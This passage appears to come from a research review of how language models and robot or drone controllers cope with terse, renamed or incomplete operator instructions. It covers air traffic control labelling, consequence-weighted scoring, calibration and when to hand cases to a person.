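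Some of the loss also occurs because changing the names makes the model less likely to recall programs it has already seen, not because it understands them less well. Le and colleagues changed the programs' inputs so that the correct outputs would be different. GPT-4o still gave the old output, apparently from memory, for 13 of the puzzle programs with the original names, five with look-alike names and two with misleading names. The names in a private control system wouldn't prompt this kind of recall.

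Names mattered much more when the models had to explain what a program was for. GPT-4o's summaries of ClassEval programs, which GPT-4o itself graded, fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 when the original names were removed. It recognised one program as the game Minesweeper, but after the renaming it described only how numbers in a grid changed. On the puzzles, whose original variable names are mostly one or two letters long, the same score fell by about three points.

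An operational parameter is more like the second task than the first. A program's code fully specifies its behaviour, so a model can work out the right answer despite a bad name. A parameter called p2 has no code to inspect. The model has only the name, the description and perhaps some sample values, so if the description is missing or vague, the name is most of the evidence. The mild effect of misleading names on code is therefore weak evidence that the effect would also be mild in a plant.

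### Misleading names against empty ones

Tajdini and colleagues directly compared the effects of function names and descriptions. They gave the models two functions that did the same job at different prices or speeds. The worse one kept the familiar name, and the better one had a new name. For example, religion.get_origin cost $0.210 per call, and religion.get_origin_1 cost $0.010. Both descriptions stated the price. The user asked for a cheap or fast option in half the tests and expressed no preference in the rest.

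| Model | Asked for cheap or fast: original names | Asked: neutral names | No preference: original names | No preference: neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.2% | 41.9% | 17.7% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.1% | 81.0% | 55.3% | 58.8% |

The older model did much worse when a familiar name was attached to the wrong function than when the names were meaningless. When the user asked for a cheap or fast option, the newer model followed the description, and the name made little difference. When the user didn't ask for either, neutral names helped it slightly, although choosing the more expensive function is hardly a mistake in that case.

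Function order also affects these scores, because the researchers averaged two orders for the neutral names but used only one for the originals. When they kept the order the same, a version of the older model further trained on function calling scored 29.6% with the original names and 59.7% with neutral ones.

Training doesn't reliably remove the problem. Tajdini and colleagues went further than function masking by penalising a model for treating equivalent functions differently when their names or order change. After this training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 60.5% on the same test with neutral names, but only 28.7% with the original names. Their system therefore replaces the names when the model is in use, then translates its calls back to the original names.

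The effect can be extreme, as it was for an older model, AgentLM-7B. The model had learned to shop on a simulated website with two actions, "search" and "click", and scored 78.9 out of 100. With neutral identifiers it scored 75.7, but with the synonyms "find" and "press" it scored only 5.5. The paper doesn't explain why ordinary synonyms lowered the score so much more than neutral identifiers did. Perhaps the familiar setting led the model to keep writing the old words. When the researchers gave each action a name that suggested the other, the score was zero, and their training method did not raise it.

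Names can mislead larger models too. In *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026), when GPT-4.1 had to convert 5 miles to kilometres, it chose advanced_convert_units over convert_units, the only correct function. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 kept planted wrong names when it cleaned up scrambled code, but not when the original code was readable. A wrong name seems to have the most influence when the other evidence is hard to read.

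A description can replace a good name if it is specific and up to date and the model is capable enough to use it. A description that covers only a general operation, or that omits how the data is stored, isn't enough, and renaming won't supply the missing facts.

A misleading name is usually worse than a meaningless one when the model is weak or the description is vague. A strong model with a clear description can often overcome either. A model can infer little from an unexplained name like c_06e4c, but a well-designed system can make it look up the meaning or ask. A plausible but wrong name, like EGREFINE's population_density, doesn't trigger that check. When nobody can confirm what a coded name means, keeping it and recording the doubt in its description is safer than replacing it with a plausible guess.

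## Is the difficulty in the wording or in what is left unsaid?

A model can fail on a terse command because the wording is unfamiliar or because the command omits information the model needs. Training on clipped language makes the wording more familiar, and rewriting turns the command into ordinary sentences, but neither supplies the missing information. Real commands often have both problems, so a low score on them doesn't show which remedy would help.

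Take an invented order at a water treatment plant:

| Version | Order |
|---|---|
| Full | "Start pump P-12 at 40% speed and stop it when tank 2 is full." |
| Terse and complete | "Start P-12 40% spd, stop when TK2 full." |
| Terse and incomplete | "Start P-12 40% spd." |

Anyone who knows the abbreviations can expand the complete terse order into the full one. The incomplete order omits when to stop the pump, so the tank would still overflow if a program expanded the order into ordinary English, such as "Please start pump P-12 at 40% speed".

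The shortening experiments by Adeyemi and colleagues suggest how much more the loss of content can matter. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell as they removed more kinds of words:

| What remained of the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 90.8% |
| All but articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar words | 82.8% |
| Nouns, verbs and numbers | 41.5% |
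| Nouns and numbers | 18.9% |

Keeping only nouns, verbs and numbers removes words such as "twice" and "more", and without them many problems have no single right answer. Part of the fall may also come from the limit on answer length, which the researchers lowered at each step, from 400 tokens for full questions to 200 for this version. GPT-5.4 solved 96.7% of the problems within 200 tokens when given the full question and told to answer in keywords, but it was not told to be brief when given the shortened questions.

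Two shortened texts of the same length can also differ in what they keep. In the *Telegraph English* tests, GPT-4o's score on fine details fell 6.3 points after a program halved the text by deleting individual tokens, including some that the questions were about. It fell only 3.1 points after telegraphic rewriting to about the same length.

### Sentence patterns and subjects

Unusual wording might hurt a model's performance even when the request leaves nothing out. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies one way this could happen. Training text on a subject tends to reuse the same sentence patterns, so a model may learn to associate a pattern with the subject and rely on that association more than on the words. The paper's example is "Where is Paris located?", which has the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. A model that correctly answers "France" may give the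 same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same pattern but no meaning.

A model could misread a clipped order if it looks like another kind of message. For example, if the model has seen strings of names and numbers mostly in status reports, it might read "P-12 40%" as the current speed of pump P-12 instead of an order to change it.

To produce the effect under controlled conditions, Shaib's team fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 statements pairing facts from Wikipedia about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact, such as the country a place is in, had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models with the usual pattern and with one from another subject. The table shows the results for the largest model (13 billion parameters).

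| Wording of the test | Usual pattern | Another subject's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Words with the opposite meaning | 93% | 56% |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 84% | 50% |
| Random words that fit the pattern | 13% | 24% |

This model lost 54 points when the original words were put in a borrowed pattern, and the smaller models lost 51 and 41. With the usual pattern, opposites worked as well as synonyms, so the meaning of the connecting words made almost no difference. Larger models did handle paraphrases of the usual statements better, with accuracy of 53% for the 1-billion-parameter model, 75% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 84% for the largest.

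These effects are large, but the design made them hard to avoid. The researchers used vague statements, such as "X has a fundamental association with Y", so that the words would not reveal the subject. That left the sentence pattern as the main clue to which kind of fact the model should supply. An operator's order, however, usually contains words such as "pump" and "speed" that make the subject clear.

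Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in ordinary training data. When OLMo-2 7B judged the tone of tweets using instructions reworded with synonyms, its accuracy was 85% for familiar instruction templates and 48% for unfamiliar ones. However, they counted a template as familiar for a given tweet if the model had already answered correctly with it, and as unfamiliar otherwise. Rewordings of templates that had worked were likely to do better anyway, so this sorting probably created part of the gap.

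GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 36% on the same test. These figures are consistent with groups of only about 15 prompts each, and the researchers couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the templates. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% in both groups. The researchers did not test reasoning models, and in the spacecraft experiment GPT-5.6 Terra did no worse in an unfamiliar style when the prompt defined the terms. The effect on current frontier models may therefore be small.

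Organisations that train their own models have more reason to worry. A plant that fine-tunes a small model on work orders written from a single template could teach it to depend on that template, so that it misreads the same order in a technician's own words.

### Training against rewriting

People also write differently to chatbots than to one another. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared the messages customers send to human agents with those they send to chatbots built on language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness, 5.3% higher for grammar and 1.4% higher for variety of vocabulary. The differences in informativeness, clarity and emotional intensity were not statistically significant.

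Zhang and Yu also describe the chatbot messages as terser, although length wasn't one of the six scores. Since the messages were about equally informative, they are a good test of wording alone. The study also directly compares training a model on the unfamiliar style with rewriting the messages before the model reads them.

The task was to match each customer's message to one of a fixed list of requests. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 13,000 messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 real messages to chatbots. For other versions of the model, they had Claude rewrite the training messages in a terse or polished style. In the terse style, a polite request for help with flights and hotels for a trip to Paris became "paris next month. flights hotels?"

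| Training messages | Test messages | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | As written | (baseline) |
| Terse rewrites | As written | −2.6% |
| Polished rewrites | As written | −1.8% |
| All three styles | As written | +2.9% |
| Original | Rewritten to resemble messages to people | −1.9% |

Training on varied styles improved classification, while rewriting the customers' messages made it slightly worse. Zhang and Yu suggest that rewriting can blur small cues to what the customer wants. Claude rewrote the messages to fit a target style, which could make a sentence more polite without making it easier to classify.

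The differences are modest. The researchers published only relative changes, for privacy reasons. If the baseline accuracy were 80%, varied training would get about 31 more messages right, and rewriting would get about 21 fewer right. Combining three versions of every message also tripled the training set, so some of the gain could come from the extra examples. There was no comparison set of the same size to rule this out.

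Surprisingly, training only on terse messages lowered accuracy on messages that were themselves fairly terse, possibly because the rewriting went too far. It lowered grammar scores by about 16%, roughly three times the gap between the real messages. A team that creates artificial shorthand for training should therefore compare it with what its operators write, and keep some ordinary sentences in the training data.

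This result favours training over automatic restyling, but only for a small, older model. It is weaker evidence about renaming database columns, because a person can check those names in advance.

### What people leave out when they instruct a robot

Xu and Wu (2026) studied omissions more directly in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Most VLAs learn from short commands that name an action, an object and a destination. Xu and Wu asked how far people depart from this form and which departures a robot can handle.

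They showed 50 students videos of a robot arm doing 15 tabletop tasks and asked how they would request the same result from another person. This produced 750 instructions. For a task with K separate movements, a full instruction has 3K parts, because each movement needs an action, an object and a destination. Xu and Wu calculated three ratios:

- coverage = parts mentioned in any form / 3K
- groundedness = parts stated directly / 3K
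- decomposition = movements described separately / K

Suppose a robot should put three mugs in a bin, and someone tells it to "put the mugs away". Each of the three movements has an action, an object and a destination, so the full task has nine parts. The instruction gives the action for all three movements and refers to the mugs as a group, but it omits the bin, so coverage is 6/9, or 0.67. The robot has to look at the table to find out which objects are meant, so only the actions count as directly stated, and groundedness is 3/9, or 0.33. One phrase covers three movements, so decomposition is also 0.33.

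As the tasks grew, people added surprisingly few words and left much more for the listener to work out:

| | One movement | Three or more movements |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 9.1 words | 15.8 words |
| Coverage | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Groundedness | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| Decomposition | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The participants had no experience with robots, so these figures don't describe trained operators. Operators share more background with their listeners, so they may leave out even more.

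### Which omissions a robot can recover

To measure how much each omission hurts performance, Xu and Wu generated instructions for 120 simulated tasks, starting from a full instruction that spelled everything out and changing one feature at a time. The table shows the results for π0.5, the best of the three models they tested. The full instruction scores lower in the last two rows because those rows cover only about 50 tasks, all of which require several movements.

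| Change to the instruction | Full instruction | Changed instruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe objects and places so that the robot must look to identify them | 38.0% | 35.2% | 2.8 points |
| State the result instead of the action | 38.0% | 33.5% | 4.5 points |
| Omit the object and destination | 38.0% | 26.9% | 11.1 points |
| State only the purpose | 38.0% | 22.8% | 15.2 points |
| Group several movements under one verb | 23.5% | 15.9% | 7.6 points |
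| Describe the objects as a set | 23.5% | 13.1% | 10.4 points |

The robot did fairly well when its camera could see the missing detail. "The bin on the left" identifies a bin as well as a name does if the robot can see it. An instruction that states the desired result usually implies the action, too. The robot did much worse when the instruction omitted the object and destination, or gave only a purpose, such as clearing the table.

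On a table with few objects, the robot can often guess what to move and where to put it, which may explain its 26.9% success rate without a stated object or destination. Guessing would succeed much less often in a control room with 50 similar valves.

Grouped instructions failed for another reason. "Put all the black items in the bin" is complete for a person who can see the table, but the robot has to work out the individual movements. Across the three models, each movement that an instruction grouped instead of listing separately lowered performance by 4.4 to 5.2 points, slightly more than a missing action, object or destination did. Software could expand a group into a list of commands without asking the operator.

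Wording may account for some of the smaller losses. The full instructions used phrasing common in the robot's training data, while "the banana should be in the bowl" both departs from that phrasing and omits the action. Wording is unlikely to explain the much larger loss from stating only a purpose.

The robot also had problems besides language, since it failed 62% of the time with full instructions. On tasks with several movements, all three models did better when they received the commands one by one, even though the commands contained no new information. The success rate of π0-FAST, one of the other models, rose from 8.2% to 19.5%.

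### A translator for drones

A translator between the person and the machine might solve both problems by using wording familiar to the machine and adding missing details from the scene. In *Speaking the Navigator's Language*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one for simulated drones. The drones' navigation model, OpenFly-Agent, had learned from detailed commands, such as one to turn right and fly 30 metres straight ahead to a rectangular gray building with a flat roof. A person would be more likely to write "Fly toward the building ahead."

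Sixteen people wrote their own instructions for 203 flights. The navigator reached the target on 31.0% of the flights with the original commands and on 11.3% with their instructions, although the routes and starting conditions were identical.

The researchers left the navigator unchanged and trained only the translator, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that reads the instruction and sees images from the drone's camera. The method works like this:

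1. A language model shortens the detailed commands, using a few human instructions as examples. This avoids the cost of collecting thousands of human instructions.
2. The navigator flies each route twice, once with each version. The researchers keep only routes where the detailed command succeeds and the short one fails, since these show that the drone can fly the route. They build a pool of 100.
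3. In each round of training, they draw 20 short commands from the pool, and the translator writes three longer versions of each.
4. The navigator flies every version, and a formula scores the flights.
5. The researchers pair up versions of the same command, marking the one with the higher score as preferred. They discard pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.05.
6. They train the translator to favour the preferred versions, using a method called direct preference optimization. The next round starts from the improved translator.

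The formula for the score is:

R = 0.5 · success + 0.3 · efficiency + 0.2 · e^(−0.1d)

Success is 1 if the drone ends within 20 metres of the target and 0 otherwise. Efficiency is the length of the reference route divided by the distance flown, capped at 1, and is 0 for a failed flight. The last term uses d, the drone's final distance from the target divided by the length of the route.

In an invented example, the reference route is 100 metres long. With version A, the drone flies 125 metres, stops 10 metres from the target and scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.99, or about 0.94. With versions B and C, it fails, stopping 60 and 90 metres away, and scores about 0.19 or slightly lower each time. The translator learns to prefer A to each of the others, but the researchers discard the pair B and C because two failures count as different only if one ends nearly three route lengths farther from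 the target than the other. The translator therefore learns almost entirely from successes.

After five rounds, the researchers tested the translator on the same 203 flights:

| Instruction given to the navigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Short, model-written | 15.3% |
| Short, expanded by a prompted model | 19.7% |
| Short, expanded by a model fine-tuned to imitate the detailed commands | 29.6% |
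| Short, expanded by the new translator | 37.9% |
| Original detailed command | 31.0% |
| Human-written | 11.3% |
| Human-written, expanded by the new translator | 32.5% |

The gain of 18 points over prompting is large. The lead of 8 points over fine-tuning is less certain, at a little under two standard errors if the tests are treated as separate. (The paper's discussion also describes the translator as untested on human instructions, which contradicts the last row.)

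The drone experiment is better evidence for rewriting than the chatbot experiment, because the drone translator learned from what happened when the navigator followed its words, whereas Claude rewrote customers' messages to resemble a general style. The translator's wording even worked better than the original commands, so a machine doesn't always perform best with the wording in its training data.

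Chen and colleagues drew the training pool from the same simulated area as these 203 flights, so the translator may have learned something about where routes there usually lead. But it also helped in areas new to the navigator, where the success rate with short commands rose from 5.0% to 20.8%. Better instructions can't make up for a lack of flying skill, and the gains were small with two weaker navigators, one of which failed every flight in new areas whatever command it received.

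The experiment doesn't separate the effect of unusual wording from that of missing content. "Fly toward the building ahead" omits the building's colour and shape, which the translator can get from the camera images. The experiment compared one image with four but had no text-only condition. If several buildings were ahead, the images alone might not show which one the person meant.

The method also takes about 300 flights to compare the translator's versions, in addition to those needed to build the pool. That's practical in a simulator, but a plant wouldn't let a model test 300 wordings on a working pump.

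### When to look and when to ask

Rewording can repair an order if the order, the scene and the available records contain everything the machine needs. "Start P-12 40% spd" leaves out when to stop the pump, but the plant's procedures might specify this, or the equipment list might show that P-12 fills only tank 2 and always runs until the tank is full. If the operator wanted only enough water for a test, neither source would contain that information, and a translator that added "until tank 2 is full" would be adding an instruction the operator didn't intend.

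Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, built a robot arm that uses a vision-language model to examine the camera image and decide whether to move the camera for another look, ask the user a question or pick up an object. They compared it with three fixed-camera methods in nine scenes. Each method had one trial per scene, which is enough to show how the approach works but not how often it succeeds.

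In several scenes, the robot needed a detail that was hidden or too small to read. Moving the camera revealed it, so the robot didn't have to ask. The two methods that asked questions also found the right object, because the user supplied the answer. In two other scenes, the object was out of view, and only the robot with the moving camera found it.

Two scenes contained several medicines, and the user hadn't specified which one they wanted. The robot couldn't work that out by looking further, but after reading the packages it could ask a better question that named the medicines, while the fixed-camera methods had to describe how the packages looked.

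A good question also has to narrow the choice. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) chooses questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty. Suppose an order could refer to any of eight pumps, all equally likely. If four are in each of two buildings, asking "Which building?" gives one bit of information and halves the list. If only one of the eight is a backup pump, asking "Do you mean the backup?" gives about 0.54 bits on average, because the answer will usually be no. Terashima et al. also consider how easy a question is to answer, since a confused user may give a wrong or uncertain reply.

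All this depends on the model detecting that something is missing. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, each running in four agent programs. Its 48 computer tasks each had complete and incomplete versions. A run counted as a success only if the agent finished the task and kept to its constraints, such as a ban on opening certain files.

The agents received no replies to their questions. To estimate how much replies would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete version.

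| Missing information | Finished the task | Succeeded | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which file to use | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the goal was missing, many agents asked or got stuck, so someone would at least notice the problem. When a constraint was missing, they finished as often as usual and broke the constraint every time. In that case, replies to the agents' questions would have raised the success rate by only 3.2 points. Agents with complete information succeeded about three quarters of the time, so this gain implies that only about 4% of the runs included a question. Questions about constraints could therefore still be useful.

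*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in agents that maintain software systems. The agents acted on the wrong target mainly because of unclear references, such as "the old one" when several things were old.

Developers sometimes look for ambiguity by having a model answer several times and checking whether the answers disagree. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this on incomplete programming tasks. For 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and test set, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved identically. The model had used the same reading each time, so comparing its answers would not reveal that the task allowed others.

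For routine orders, it is safer to decide in advance which details are essential. For example, a plant could require every order to start a pump to include a stopping point. If the model leaves the stopping point blank, like the unfilled entries in OrbitTAMP's mission specifications, ordinary software can check the plant's records and then prompt the operator. This works only if the model leaves missing values blank instead of guessing, so the software should also require it to cite the words or record that supplied each value.

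## Which misreadings matter in live operations?

Operators can't stop to confirm every order, so an organisation needs to know which of a model's mistakes would do harm. Whether two errors in a hundred are tolerable depends on what the errors are, so a high average, such as GPT-5.6 Terra's 98% on spacecraft commands, isn't enough to show that capable models will close the gap. Air traffic control is a good place to study this because its language is terse and standardised, and a small mistake can endanger aircraft.

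### The parts of an instruction

Controllers and pilots use phraseology set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. An instruction has up to four main parts, as in "BAW123, after ALPHA climb FL250":

| Part | Words | Meaning | A possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callsign | BAW123 | The aircraft that should act | BAW132, so the wrong aircraft climbs |
| Condition | after ALPHA | Only once it has passed the point ALPHA | Omitted, so the aircraft climbs too early |
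| Action | climb | What it should do | Descend |
| Value | FL250 | Flight level 250, or about 25,000 feet | FL350, so it climbs 10,000 feet too far |

Even standard phrases can be hard to tell apart on the radio. *Lessons Learned in ATCO2* (Zuluaga-Gomez, Nigmatulina and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "to two thousand", which sounds like "two two thousand", or 22,000. It also reports that speech systems built for one airport generally don't transfer well to another, so a shared phraseology doesn't remove local differences.

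A transcript with a dangerous error can have the same word error rate as one with a harmless error. Suppose a controller says, "Speedbird one two three, hello, descend flight level two four zero." One transcript drops "hello" and another changes "four" to "five". Each has one mistake in 11 words, a word error rate of 9%. The first transcript is safe to act on, but acting on the second would send the aircraft to a level 1,000 feet too high, where there may be other traffic.

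### Weighting errors by consequence

Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences change how good a model looks in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*. Five controllers labelled the actions and other parts of 500 transcribed instructions from US and European air traffic. The eight types of action cover altitude, heading, speed, runways, taxiing, clearances, the order of traffic and handovers to another controller.

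To set the weights, 40 controllers from China, Singapore and India rated from 0 to 10 how serious it would be to miss or misread each kind of information. Callsigns, altitudes and runways averaged about 8.8 and received a weight of 1. Headings received 0.8, conditions 0.5, speeds and radio frequencies 0.4, and greetings and filler words 0.

A simple weighted average still lets a model make up for a lost altitude by getting several minor details right. Chang and colleagues therefore use a score that falls steeply when any part is missing. Their formula simplifies to:

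score = 0.00001^(missed weight / total weight)

Their worked example is an instruction for an Air Malta flight to turn to a heading and contact the tower on a given frequency. The callsign, heading, frequency and controller's name have a total weight of 2.4.

| Missed part | Unweighted score | Weighted average | Consequence-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (0.4) | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Heading (0.8) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.02 |

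(The full test scores each action separately and then averages them, so an error in one action doesn't ruin the score of another.)

The absolute scores depend on an arbitrary constant, 0.00001. Chang and colleagues report that changing it made no difference, but by their formula, a constant of 0.001 would raise the score for the missed frequency from 0.15 to 0.32. The fact that models score lower on this scale than on an ordinary one therefore means little.

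The better evidence for the consequence-aware score is that controllers tend to agree with it. When they rated how well 200 model outputs preserved an instruction's meaning, their ratings correlated at 0.68 with that score and at 0.44 with the ordinary one.

### How the ranking changes

The table shows how eight models did when the prompt gave only the labels and their definitions. The ordinary score is F1 on the labelled parts, and the last column is the share of instructions for which the model got every action and every scored part right.

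| Model | Ordinary score (rank) | Consequence-aware score (rank) | Whole instruction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.737 (1) | 0.541 (1) | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.720 (2) | 0.451 (3) | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.667 (3) | 0.487 (2) | 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.647 (4) | 0.338 (6) | 26% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.644 (5) | 0.343 (5) | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.634 (6) | 0.431 (4) | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.546 (7) | 0.255 (7) | 20% |
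| Qwen3-8B | 0.308 (8) | 0.109 (8) | 8% |

The best model and the two weakest keep their ranks. The clearest change is that GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 swap fourth and sixth place. An organisation choosing by the ordinary score would slightly prefer GPT-4o-mini, although Haiku got the whole instruction right ten percentage points more often. DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.1 could be due to chance.

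The controllers' weights explain little of these changes. Giving every part the same weight leaves the order unchanged, and exact match, the share of instructions that are entirely correct, gives almost the same order. The changes arise mainly because one missing part can spoil an instruction. An organisation without 40 experts to survey can therefore learn much of the same thing from exact match, although it would still need weights to count a wrong altitude differently from a wrong frequency.

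Some of the low scores also reflect labelling rules. In "turn left heading two eight zero", the model had to label "turn left" as the action and the rest as the value. Many models put the whole phrase under one label and lost credit for the heading, even though the number was still there. GPT-5.4 kept the number in 86 of 93 such cases. Adding rules and examples to the prompt raised the average share of headings labelled correctly across four models from 21% to 77%.

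Missing conditions are a more serious problem. Across the eight models, conditions were missing or mislabelled in about half of the actions that scored below 0.10. With the longer prompt, the four models still labelled only 54% of conditions correctly. Controllers disagreed widely about how serious a lost condition is, probably because that depends on the condition. "After passing RIVER" can keep two aircraft apart, while other conditions are general cautions, yet all have the same weight.

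Fine-tuning on 2,035 labelled examples, with extra weight on the critical parts, raised the share of instructions Qwen3-8B got entirely right from 8% to 58%. Fine-tuning without the extra weight reached 40%, but it made two passes through the examples instead of three, so the weighting may not explain the whole difference. DeepSeek with the longer prompt scored 61%, the highest figure in the study.

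These tests date from April and May 2026, and newer models would probably do better. But the tests used clean transcripts, and in a control tower the models would also have to handle speech recognition errors.

### Models in the controller's seat

Issuing instructions is harder than labelling them. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller for a Cessna on a sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. They transcribed the radio traffic from a real flight, gave each model the pilot's 36 messages one at a time, and compared its replies with the real controllers'.

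The five prompts ranged from a short description of the role to a detailed script. Each ended with the same phraseology rules, which required the model to shorten the callsign to "5 Mike Tango", keep to one short transmission, and read headings and frequencies digit by digit, with "niner" for 9. The scores below measure, from 0 to 1, how closely the replies matched the real controllers' words and word order.

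| Prompt | What it adds | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The role of a controller | 0.244 |
| 2 | The airport, runway and local frequencies | 0.243 |
| 3 | Priorities: safety, then separation, then traffic flow | 0.243 |
| 4 | Strict rules, permitted frequencies and examples of mistakes | 0.216 |
| 5 | Set replies to expected pilot messages | 0.159 |

Under the fifth prompt, models kept answering "Roger". Ghazanfari and colleagues attribute this to error accumulation, in which each "Roger" joins the conversation history and makes another more likely. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controllers' words, the score rose to 0.224.

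The script was also at fault. In the paper's main example, the pilot confirms staying at or below 1,400 feet, and the model answers "Roger" when it should end radar service and hand the flight to Hayward Tower. The fifth prompt lists that message and gives "Roger" as the required reply, so the model was following a bad instruction. Anyone who writes set replies for a plant could make the same mistake, and it would affect every operator who sends that message.

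GPT-5.5 then graded a sample of the replies from 1 to 5. Across the nine models, the replies averaged about 4.1 for using the callsign correctly and for brevity, but only 2.1 for giving the right instruction. The best model overall, GPT-5.4, scored 2.86 for correctness. These grades cover only the replies closest to the real ones, so a random sample might have scored lower.

A human expert graded 180 of the replies about a point higher than GPT-5.5 did, though correctness still scored lowest. The expert could see GPT-5.5's grades, which may have influenced the expert's ratings. Some of those ratings are also hard to defend, such as full marks for a reply that invented traffic on a runway.

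Two replies to the same message show what the low scores mean. The pilot was about to land and said "full stop", meaning the aircraft would stay on the ground. Gemma-2-9B used the right callsign but told the plane, still in the air, to taxi "to the run-up via zulu". It apparently copied that phrase from a worked example, included in some prompts, of a flight out of a different airport. Qwen2.5-14B also used the right callsign but sent the pilot to ground control on a frequency it had made up.

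Part of the task was impossible because the models had only the text of the conversation. The real controllers could see other aircraft and warned the pilot about birds on the runways. Worked examples made the replies sound more like a controller's but did not clearly improve GPT-5.5's grades.

One flight is enough to show that a model can sound right while giving a wrong instruction, and that a longer prompt can make it worse. It doesn't show how often this would happen at another airport or in heavier traffic. The study's 19,440 replies all answer the same 36 messages. The pilot's words were also fixed, so the pilot couldn't question a bad instruction, as a real one might.

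### Calibration

Software could act on a model's confident answers and send the rest to a person, but this requires calibration, which means that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct.

In *SHIFT-JEV* (October 2026), Saeed, Kumar and colleagues tested small models that choose from a fixed list and give each option a probability. They fine-tuned the models on tasks such as classifying general news and then applied temperature scaling. The unfamiliar test tasks included matching bank customers' messages to one of 77 intents, or types of request, and sorting financial news into 20 topics.

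Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. If two options score 4 points apart, the higher one gets a probability of 98%. With T = 4, the gap shrinks to 1 point and the probability falls to 73%. The order of the options never changes, so the method can correct overconfidence but not wrong answers.

The calibration error below is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

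| Test | Model | Accuracy before | After | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank messages | Qwen3-0.6B | 18.4% | 19.2% | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 55.4% | 56.3% | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Financial news | Qwen3-0.6B | 27.6% | 38.2% | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 60.2% | 59.5% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Average of nine shifted tests | Qwen3-0.6B | 57.5% | 64.2% | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 80.4% | 80.1% | 0.18 | 0.08 |

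Calibration brought the smaller model's confidence on the bank messages much closer to its real accuracy, but didn't improve that accuracy. In a separate run, training the model on 300 labelled bank messages raised its accuracy from 18% to 47%.

A model can also be well calibrated on average yet fail completely at one site. A model that is always 90% sure valve 3 is on the steam line could be well calibrated across the two plants but wrong every time at the second.

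### When to hand a case to a person

Saeed and colleagues also let the models abstain. Their system estimates the risk of each answer and withholds answers whose risk is above a threshold. They accept a threshold only if separate test examples give them 90% confidence that the error rate among the answers given is below a target. The guarantee holds only while new inputs resemble those examples.

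With a target error rate of 10%, the smaller model on average answered 33% of the inputs in the shifted tests and got 5.2% of those answers wrong, while the larger one answered 60% and got 6.2% wrong. But the error rate still exceeded the target in 4 of 27 tests for the smaller model and 6 of 27 for the larger. With a simpler threshold based only on the probability of the top answer, the smaller model's error rate exceeded the target in 15 tests.

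With a target of 5%, the system withheld all of the smaller model's answers to shifted inputs, so it made no errors on them but was no use. Reports of a low error rate should therefore include the share of cases the model answered.

Checking that a model meets a strict target also takes many test examples. Even if a model makes no mistakes, it takes 45 test examples to be 90% confident that its error rate is below 5%, and about 2,300 for a rate below 0.1%. A perfect score on Chang and colleagues' 500 instructions would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 0.5%.

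When the right answer wasn't on the list, both models should have withheld every answer, but each withheld only about 40%. The same problem could arise when an operator's order matches none of the available functions.

A more cautious threshold also gives people more work. In this invented example, a plant's model reads 1,000 orders a day, and a person takes 30 seconds to check each one it passes on.

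| Rule | Orders acted on automatically | Errors among them | Orders sent to a person | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 1,000 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Send the least certain fifth | 800 | 16 | 200 | 1 h 40 min |
| Send the least certain half | 500 | 5 | 500 | 4 h 10 min |

The first 200 checks prevent 44 errors, or about one for every five checks. The next 300 prevent 11, or one for every 27. If the person gets 2% of the checked orders wrong, the daily total becomes 20 errors with 200 checks and 15 with 500, so the extra two and a half hours of checking prevent only five errors a day.

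Those five may still be worth preventing if they could flood a building. As a simple rule, the system should ask a person when:

chance of error × cost of the error > cost of the check

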